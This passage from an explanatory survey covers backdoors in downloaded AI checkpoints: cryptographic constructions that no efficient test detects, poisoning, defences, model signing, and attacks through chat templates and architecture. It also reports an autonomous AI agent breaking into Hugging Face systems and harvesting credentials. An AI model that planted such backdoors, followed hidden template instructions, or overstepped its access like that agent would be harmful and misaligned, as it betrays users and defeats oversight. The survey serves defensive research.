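which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, a security parameter such as the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. Trying every key is not efficient, because each extra bit doubles the work.

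Black-box undetectability assumes that a test can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the test can also use the complete model, including its weights. A backdoor with the trigger "cf" is not even black-box undetectable, since a scan of the whole vocabulary would find it.

### A trigger that nobody else can write

The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signature scheme gives its user a secret key for signing messages and a public key that anyone can use to check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others.

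Suppose a bank pays a contractor to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The contractor treats each application as three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$, and $n$ further bits $\sigma$ that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the requested amount. They then deliver

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

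To get a loan approved, the contractor sets $y$ to the value that means approval, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into the unimportant bits. This changes at most $n+1$ bits of the application. Any input the bank found on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree would contain a forged signature, so no efficient search will find one. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist.

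Catching one triggered application doesn't help the bank either, because each one has its own signature, so a filter that deletes a known trigger from every input won't work. Fine-tuning may not help, since the signature check gives the same negative result on all ordinary data. If the check ends in a suitable threshold unit, the gradients for its weights are zero, though weight decay would still shrink the weights.

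Text has less room for a signature than a set of numbers does. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax filing in which the attacker chooses between spellings such as "133 East 64th Street" and "133 E 64th St." A signature of a few hundred bits would need a few hundred such choices, so a long document may have room for one but a tweet does not.

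A defender who can read the weights may notice the part of the network that checks signatures, but still couldn't produce a triggered input. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built backdoors with a similar property in transformers and called them unelicitable. Their method compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights, according to Kaneko (2026) in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Even with the weights, no efficient search finds an input that activates the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. A defender might therefore be able to tell that such a model has been altered without learning what the backdoor does.

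### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

The white-box result is for random Fourier features, a method of training a classifier with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a normal distribution and the offsets $b_i$ uniformly, then trains only the weights $w_i$. The attacker changes only how the vectors are drawn, choosing a secret vector $k$ and drawing each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is almost exactly halfway between two integers. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, so every term in the sum changes sign and the predicted class flips. For example, if $g_i\cdot x+b_i=0.1$ and $g_i\cdot k=3.5$, the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81.

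The attacker's vectors lie in thin parallel layers, so researchers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In many dimensions, someone who doesn't know the direction of $k$ would find it very hard to tell these vectors from ordinary normal ones. For a quantum computer, telling them apart is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points. Nobody has proved that those problems are hard, but much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers assumes they are.

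The proof turns any successful backdoor test into a solution to the lattice problem. Given vectors of unknown origin, a researcher could train the rest of the classifier on them and run the test. The result would reveal which distribution the vectors came from, which is the task assumed to be infeasible. The same paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

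This backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get $k$, then use it on any input. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the key gives the attacker any advantage, and it may give little. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than those the key provides.

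Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the attack with two standard Python libraries, NumPy and SciPy, which is good evidence that it needs no special tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but this is weak evidence that the attack is undetectable, since another test might detect it. By default, they also used a sampler that only approximates the distribution in the proof.

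### Which premises a real checkpoint meets

A downloaded language model meets some of the premises of these proofs. Its publisher may have controlled the whole training process, and the user has limited computing power. But the black-box theorem assumes that the defender can't read the weights, so it applies to a model behind a company's interface rather than to a downloaded file. The white-box theorem requires a single layer of random weights that training never changes. It also requires inputs to which an attacker can add a vector, which isn't possible with words.

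The known random distribution is especially important because, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, it specifies what weights without a backdoor look like. In an ordinary language model, all the weights come from training, and nobody has a comparably simple description of their distribution. The 2022 paper's conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible goes well beyond its white-box theorem.

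*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relaxes some of these premises by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient test can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. An attacker can then plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in any neural network, including a language model, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their models after training. This kind of obfuscation is still far too slow to be practical.

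Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks. In their models, the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ whole-number inputs into $m$ values. The later layers can compute almost any function that neither greatly stretches nor greatly shrinks differences between its inputs. Even an honestly drawn matrix maps some different inputs to nearly the same values, but finding such a pair is computationally infeasible. The attacker chooses a vector $z$ in advance and draws the matrix to suit it, so that $x$ and $x+z$ give nearly the same output for every $x$. Unlike the usual backdoor, this one keeps the output the same when it should change. An image-matching system, for instance, could accept an altered picture as equivalent to the original.

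Even with unlimited computing power, no test can detect the altered matrix with an advantage above $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But that bound is not negligible in the earlier sense. If the layer compresses its input 100-fold, the bound is about 0.1.

Two more papers from 2026 deal with modern image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* covers pretrained multilayer networks, and its proof relies on the difficulty of finding a direction that involves only a few coordinates and in which random data varies slightly too much. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that its backdoors withstood several defences, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

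| Construction | What the proof guarantees | What an ordinary downloaded language model lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to a classifier | Nobody without the key can find a triggered input | A defender who cannot read the weights, which hiding the backdoor requires |
| Random features | No efficient test of the weights detects the backdoor | A single layer of untrained random weights |
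| Obfuscated network | No efficient test of the weights detects the backdoor | Honest developers who obfuscate their models |
| Deep network with a fixed first layer | No test at all has more than a small advantage | A fixed, random, compressing first layer |
| Cryptographic circuit in a transformer | No efficient search of the weights finds a triggered input | Nothing obvious, but the proof does not hide the circuit |

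### Defending without finding the backdoor

Since some backdoors can't be found by examining a model, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. The defender sees a particular input while the model is running and has to decide whether it is the trigger. The task is a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function $f$ from some class and a distribution of inputs.
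2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

The trigger $x^*$ must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could pick both functions after seeing it could make the two cases look identical. The random choice also makes the game easier for the defender than it is in practice, where attackers choose their own triggers.

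A defender with unlimited computing power can learn a function from a small random sample of the suspect model's answers and use it to predict the answer on a given input. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the model's answer. Each sample has to be small enough that it usually misses the inputs whose answers the attacker changed. This works if $\varepsilon$, the fraction of inputs affected, is far below $1/d$, where $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. If $d$ were a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. That would include a signature trigger but might exclude a strange word in web text.

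If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of models, an efficient defence exists for that class, but a defence doesn't always require learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applies to the input before it reaches an output, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs must be at the end of a long branch.

Christiano and colleagues proved, however, that if obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits. Neural networks can implement such circuits, so no efficient defence would then protect every possible network. But the original function in the proof is itself obfuscated, so the result doesn't show that defences must fail on networks trained in the usual way.

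#### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs and does no harm if there are none. For example, suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a few secret pairs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then asks it to add the two results. The program almost certainly never receives one of the secret pairs. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error even less likely.

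They adapted the idea to models that predict a number whose true value is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a prediction for $x^*$, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through $x^*$ and extrapolates, then repeats this and takes the median. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of inputs. Its accuracy guarantee is much looser than the one the original model has to meet. In the basic version, it is 2,000 times looser for a model with 100 inputs.

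Similar results exist for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs. All of them rely on assumptions about the true answers, but the only assumption about the suspect model concerns its average accuracy, which the defender can measure. That makes the method attractive against an unknown attacker, but no such simple formula is known for whether a film review is positive.

### What poisoned data cannot hide

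All the cryptographic attackers above control something other than the training labels, such as the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko proved that an attacker who can only supply labelled examples cannot get the same protection. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and a model learns the rule from 10,000 labelled examples. A defender with that many examples could learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will fail.

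Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. A harder rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. Under that rule, both sides scored 48–51% on new sequences, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

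The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone who downloads a checkpoint normally lacks. In another test, Kaneko used a trigger search to obtain such examples from backdoored models. Each trigger consisted of several strings that all had to be present. The search, which was given the target sentence, worked for up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten. Kaneko's theorem rules out one kind of cryptographic protection for poisoned data, but it doesn't show that a poisoned model is easy to detect.

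### When the trigger could be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument does not depend on limits on computing power. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to answer "cat".

Two developers could have identical copies of a dataset in which several hundred cats wear hats. The first developer's copy contains the hats because an attacker put them there, and the second's because somebody collected photographs from a website about pets in costumes. The same training produces the same model from both copies, so no test of the data or the weights can show which developer was attacked, however much computing power it uses.

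A defender can still suspect the hats if they know that cats seldom wear them, or that the hats show signs of editing. Those are assumptions about honest data or about the attacker, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs some. Such an assumption is easy to accept when the trigger is a meaningless string that makes an agent send out passwords, but much harder when it is a hat or an ordinary word. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by proving that, except in very small settings, no detector can work without assumptions about the attacker. They stress that detectors designed for specific situations can still work.

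Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is strong if adding one more example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples with the same feature. To measure this, they trained 100,000 models for each of eight attacks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. The assumption held clearly for seven attacks. In the eighth, each subset contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger appeared to have no strength until they used smaller subsets.

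In one test, the attacker had poisoned 750 training images, and the model's accuracy on images with the trigger was 19.9%. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the 5,000 most suspicious images and retrained the model, which raised this accuracy to 85.1% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.6% to 85.1%. At least 4,250 of the removed images were not poisoned, so the method worked without precisely identifying the poisoned ones. However, it needs the training data, which publishers of checkpoints often don't release.

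### What a detector's success can show

The cryptographic proofs show that certain backdoors escape every efficient test, but they don't cover the attacks researchers have published. A single good test is enough to rule out undetectability in the formal sense. For example, the automatic check for Lazarus edits has an advantage of about 0.82, so Lazarus is not white-box undetectable.

A filter's failure to detect a sentence-structure trigger doesn't prove that the trigger is undetectable, because another test may succeed. Kaneko's defender, given labelled examples, learned to recognise such triggers with 84% accuracy.

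Success on known attacks also can't rule out an undetectable one. A detector could catch every published backdoor without contradicting any of these theorems, because its test set would contain only attacks that some efficient test can catch. Its detection rate wouldn't measure how well it works against an attacker who used a different construction. The theorems don't show that such an attacker exists either, and an attacker doesn't need cryptography if a simple backdoor already passes the checks that users run. None of the proofs covers a language model trained and published in the ordinary way, so it is still unknown whether such a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test of its weights would find.

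## What can establish trust in a downloaded checkpoint

When tests of the weights can't rule out a backdoor, a user can still check where a checkpoint came from. Trust in the checkpoint depends on four separate claims: that nobody has altered the file, that it comes from the named publisher, that the publisher made it as described, and that it behaves safely. For example, an unaltered file from a well-known company can contain a backdoor, and a harmless model can come from an impostor.

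| Check | Unaltered? | From the named publisher? | Made as described? | Behaves safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, if the expected value comes from a trustworthy source | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes, since the publisher signed it | Yes, if the user knows whose signature to expect | No | No |
| Provenance record | Yes, if it is signed and includes the file's hash | Yes, on the same conditions as a signature | Only as far as the user trusts its author, or can repeat the process | No |
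| File scan | No | No | No | Finds some malicious code; says little about the weights |
| Evaluation | No | No | Weak evidence at most | Only on inputs like those in the test |

Anyone who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash next to it, and many pages in the Caffe Model Zoo listed no hash. A signature is harder to fake, because an attacker needs the publisher's key or account. A provenance record describes how the file was made, including the data, code and starting checkpoint, but a dishonest publisher can sign a false record.

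### Model signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend that developers sign a model during training and that users check the signature whenever they upload, deploy or build on the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool hashes each file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs this manifest, so the check fails if any listed file changes.

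Publishers can sign a checkpoint with their own keys or through a service called Sigstore. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that a Sigstore user logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and a public log records the signature. The publisher has no long-lived key for an attacker to steal. The log shows who signed the file, but not which site distributed it.

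Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, because an altered model would either fail the check or carry a signature that could be traced to the attacker. Signatures give this protection only if users know whose signature to expect. PoisonGPT's creators could have validly signed the model under their misspelt account name, and a user who overlooked the missing letter would have seen the check pass.

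Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has adopted the same signing standard. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators still have to enforce signature checks on downloads by hand.

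Developers who write code around models seem to check even less. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, for example because loading them could run hidden code. They found 3,757 of these (22.1%) in public code on GitHub. They extracted recurring patterns of use from 1,156 files, and none of the patterns included a provenance check. The sample covers only projects that use flagged models, so it probably overrepresents careless developers. It would also miss checks that a company runs before a model reaches its code.

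### Trusting Trust

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described a version of this problem in compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into machine code. An altered compiler adds a secret password when it compiles the login program. When it compiles a clean copy of the compiler's own source code, it builds both of these tricks into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source, so people who read the source code of both programs will find nothing wrong, even though every compiler built with the altered one has the backdoor.

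A poisoned checkpoint can play the same role as Thompson's compiler. Even if a developer fine-tunes it with trusted code on data they have read line by line, the resulting model can still contain a backdoor, because some backdoors survive fine-tuning.

Software has partial remedies. David A. Wheeler showed that a user can expose a compiler like Thompson's by rebuilding it from source using a second, independent compiler and comparing the results bit by bit. If building a program from the same source always produces the same bytes, anyone can check a published program by rebuilding it. Over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux operating system, pass such rebuild tests, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026).

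These remedies require readable source code and a repeatable build. A model's training data and training code are the closest thing it has to source code, and publishers often keep the data private. Even if they released the data, a search might miss the poison, as *Winter Soldier* showed.

Repeating the training is expensive and may not produce the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors differ in how they add long lists of numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of processor can end up with different weights, even with the same data order and random seed. *Hawkeye* (2026) reports that results can vary even on a single type of processor,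 and that turning off the features responsible often makes the computation much slower.

### Quantised copies and other derived versions

People who run open models on their own computers typically use a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Someone other than the developer usually makes it. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) count over 1.8 million Hugging Face files in GGUF, the most common format for such copies.

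The developer's signature on the original weights does not cover quantised copies. Whoever made a copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that they quantised the weights faithfully. To check, a user would have to repeat the quantisation and compare the results.

Liu and Tsai examined whether users could do this for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026. None of the 198 that contained suitable files recorded all the necessary information. The original weights and other inputs seemed to be available for 148, but none fully documented the software environment. The environment matters because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice and can change the stored weights.

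Some of these copies can be reproduced exactly. Liu and Tsai rebuilt eight published files from four repositories after working out details that the model pages had omitted. On one common type of processor, seven of the eight rebuilt files had exactly the same weights as the published ones. A single compiler setting also removed the differences between the platforms they compared, with almost no effect on quality. Publishers could therefore make most new copies much easier to check.

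They would also have to publish their calibration data, the statistics gathered by running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these statistics from the same text, 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in one model came out different.

An exact match would only show that nobody tampered with the model during conversion. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack in which a model seems harmless at full precision but becomes malicious when quantised. Conversion without tampering would still activate this attack, and would also preserve many ordinary backdoors.

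Fine-tuned and merged models are harder to verify because their weights are supposed to differ from the original's. A signed statement can name the parent model, but a user can't confirm that claim by comparing hashes. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers had built 419 models on 136 of the flagged ones. Of the 24 models built on one popular flagged model, only 4 had moved to a safer file format.

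### Attempts to verify training

Researchers have looked for ways to check a training run without repeating all of it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier repeats some of the steps between them. The repeated steps rarely give exactly the same results, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that this tolerance made it possible to forge proofs, and proposes that trainers supply extra information to cancel out the effects of different hardware.

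A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone performed a computation correctly without revealing their data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning and ties them to records of where the data came from. But this approach is slow. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 2 billion weights would need up to 200 seconds per update.

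Liu and Sharma's own method is much faster. For each update, software on the trainer's machine records fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It links the records so that changing one breaks the chain. It also repeats a random sample of about 1% of the updates and compares the results. In a test on a model with 2 billion weights, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

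If these random checks were the only safeguard, a trainer who used undeclared data in $k$ updates would escape detection with probability $(1-0.01)^k$. This is 0.7% for 500 updates, but 82% for 20. In tests that spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, Liu and Sharma detected nearly all attacks big enough to matter. An attacker who concentrated the poison in a few updates would be more likely to escape detection, provided the model still learned the backdoor.

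The fast version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and assumes that the trainer can't imitate or alter it, which is a strong assumption about a capable developer. The certificate covers only which data the trainer used, so a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would still receive a valid certificate. So would a developer who openly started from a checkpoint that somebody else had poisoned.

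### A model is more than its weights

A downloaded model usually includes other files, and an attacker can use those without touching the weights.

The oldest danger in a downloaded checkpoint is its file format. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when opened. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two pickle-based models that gave an attacker remote access to the victim's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them, and they apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

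Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, which holds tables of numbers and no executable code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes a tool that automatically converts older PyTorch files. The format protects the user's computer when the file loads, but the weights in the file can still contain a backdoor.

Some models also need their own Python code, which libraries normally run only if the user gives permission. Nguyen and colleagues found developers who had given this permission to flagged models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws, fixed in May 2026, that let a model's code run without permission in Hugging Face's popular Diffusers library.

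#### Architecture

A model's code can contain a backdoor of its own. Gu and colleagues assumed that a customer who had specified the architecture would notice extra parts, but someone who downloads a complete model often gets the architecture from the publisher too. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, added a small component to models that handle images and text. It replaces an internal vector $h(x)$ with

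$$h'(x) = h(x) + T(x)\,s,$$

where $T(x)$ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and the vector $s$ steers the model towards the target behaviour. When the trigger is absent, the model computes exactly what it did before.

A scanner that examines only the learned weights would miss a trigger detector in the model's program logic, so Briglia and colleagues propose auditing that logic as well. This should be easier than interpreting weights because a person can read the detector's code, although an attacker can make it look like an ordinary part of a complex model.

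#### Chat templates

Most chat models come with a chat template, a short program that puts the conversation into the format the model expects. Fogel and colleagues altered templates so that they added hidden instructions whenever the user's message contained a trigger. They left the weights unchanged, so comparing them with a trusted copy would not have revealed the attack.

Across 18 models, the trigger reduced average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change. On a benchmark for agents, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases with two models and in 19% with a third, which often ran out of room for its reasoning or focused on the user's task.

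Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of the altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They documented a completed scan for one of these models, and it showed no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, and a template is text that the platform treats as a setting. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had promised a fix when the study appeared.

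Users can defend against a tampered template more easily than against poisoned weights, because they can compare the template with the one in the developer's original repository. Many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a difference isn't proof of tampering, but it shows which lines to read. Signing the template along with the weights would also prevent substitution, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign the whole bundle.

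### What has happened in the field

Real attackers have mostly combined false names with ordinary malware. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a repository that imitated an OpenAI model for finding personal information in text. Its loading script installed a program that steals data from Windows computers. According to The Hacker News (2026), the repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated the download count, so popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine.

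The correct name can lead to the wrong model, because if a developer deletes or renames an account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and upload a different model at the same address. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found and demonstrated this weakness and warned Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but its work did not uncover an attack. A user can avoid the problem by checking the download against a hash or signature obtained from the original developer.

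In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers, after which the agent collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified the agent as its own. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models. If someone had, hashes computed by the hub could have matched the altered files, but checking them against a signature made with the developer's own key would have failed.

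ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that a security group called malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. Two had malware attached after the weights and a chat template that made the model suggest a command to start the malware. The other three had chat templates containing instructions for coding agents to download and run a script.

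The publisher of the first two had uploaded them with clean templates and added the malicious instructions four days later. A user who checked the first version and then updated automatically would have been exposed to them, so a check has to apply to a specific version of the files, not to the repository as a whole.

Five repositories out of 3.27 million is a tiny share. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found unsafe or suspicious issues in a much larger share, about 51,700 of more than four million models. The numbers measure different things, because a file can be unsafe even if nobody meant harm. Neither number measures how many models have backdoors in their weights, and malspark's scan looked at templates and at data after the weights.

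### Has anyone attacked with poisoned weights?

None of these incidents involved a backdoor in the weights, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using one against real victims. PoisonGPT did have altered weights, but its creators made it as a demonstration. News reports about "backdoors" in models often refer to malware that gives an attacker remote access, like the malicious pickle files on Hugging Face.

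How much the lack of cases shows depends on how likely people are to discover one. Suppose attackers have published $N$ backdoored models, and each has an independent probability $d$ of public exposure. The probability of having seen no cases is

$$(1-d)^N.$$

With $d = 5\%$, this is 60% for 10 models and 0.6% for 100. The lack of cases would then be strong evidence against a hundred such models but weak evidence against ten. Nobody knows the real value of $d$. It may be close to zero for a backdoor that an attacker has planted but never used, since it would have caused no harm to investigate.

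Attackers may also have had little reason to poison weights, because a malicious loading script works immediately and requires no knowledge of machine learning. This is a plausible reason to think poisoned weights are rare today, but it could weaken as hubs get better at finding malicious code and templates, or as more agents get access to valuable systems.

### The case for distrust, premise by premise

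The argument that a user often cannot establish a checkpoint's safety has five premises:

1. A backdoored model can pass the tests that users normally run.
2. Users have no reliable way to find or remove an unknown backdoor.
3. Signatures and provenance records do not show what a model has learned.
4. Outsiders cannot confirm how a developer trained a large model.
5. The hidden behaviour could cause serious harm.

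Planting a backdoor sometimes visibly damages a model's performance. It sharply lowered one coding agent's benchmark score, but the Lazarus edits had no clear effect on another's. A user's tests may therefore catch a careless attacker's model, but the premise about ordinary tests still holds if a careful attacker's model can pass them.

Combining scanners, comparisons with a base model and further training should stop more backdoors than any one of them alone, because an attacker has to evade them all. But attackers can run public scanners too, and a model poisoned during pretraining has no clean base model for comparison.

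The premise about signatures is true, but it may not matter much for most people, because they can use official releases. Large developers have reputations to protect, and people already rely on companies similarly when they install an operating system. In the recorded cases, the malicious repositories came from impostors and little-known accounts, which supports this view. Choosing an official release and checking its source is probably the most useful precaution for an ordinary user.

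Downloading a checkpoint from its developer greatly reduces the number of people a user has to trust, but the user still has to trust everyone who could influence the training. An honest company can release a backdoored model without knowing it if an employee has altered the weights or an outsider has poisoned the web pages the model was trained on. Developers also typically publish full-precision weights, so many users who need a smaller version rely on one made by a stranger.

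*Training Witnesses* is the best counterexample to the fourth premise because it makes some training runs checkable with modest overhead. However, the largest model trained in these runs had 2 billion weights, and a user benefits only if the developer adopted the method before training began. Most existing checkpoints have no such certificate. The premise could become false for new models, but harmful data in an honestly declared dataset would remain a problem.

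The last premise depends on what the model is allowed to do. Limiting its permissions can replace much of the trust a user would otherwise need. This answers the argument almost completely for a model that sorts holiday photographs. It works less well when the output itself can cause harm, as with insecure code or false medical advice, because checking every output takes work and makes the model less useful.

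The five premises are therefore hardest to answer when a model of uncertain origin does important work that nobody checks. In other cases, a user may have good reason to run a model they cannot prove is safe.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's voluntary 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely advises developers to provide hashes or signatures for their models and to keep provenance data. It advises organisations that acquire a model to verify its integrity and provenance, scan it and test it before use. NIST's 2025 report on attacks also recommends using safer formats such as safetensors and treating models as untrusted components when designing an application.

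*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives a similar list for model packaging, including signed files, isolated environments for loading models, and reproducible builds. Most of these measures are practical today, but reproducible builds are not, at least for training and for most quantised copies.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. They must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components "where appropriate". Developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attacks and protect them with adequate cybersecurity.

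The Act does not prescribe a specific test for backdoors, so a company that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded checkpoint has to choose suitable checks and be able to justify them.
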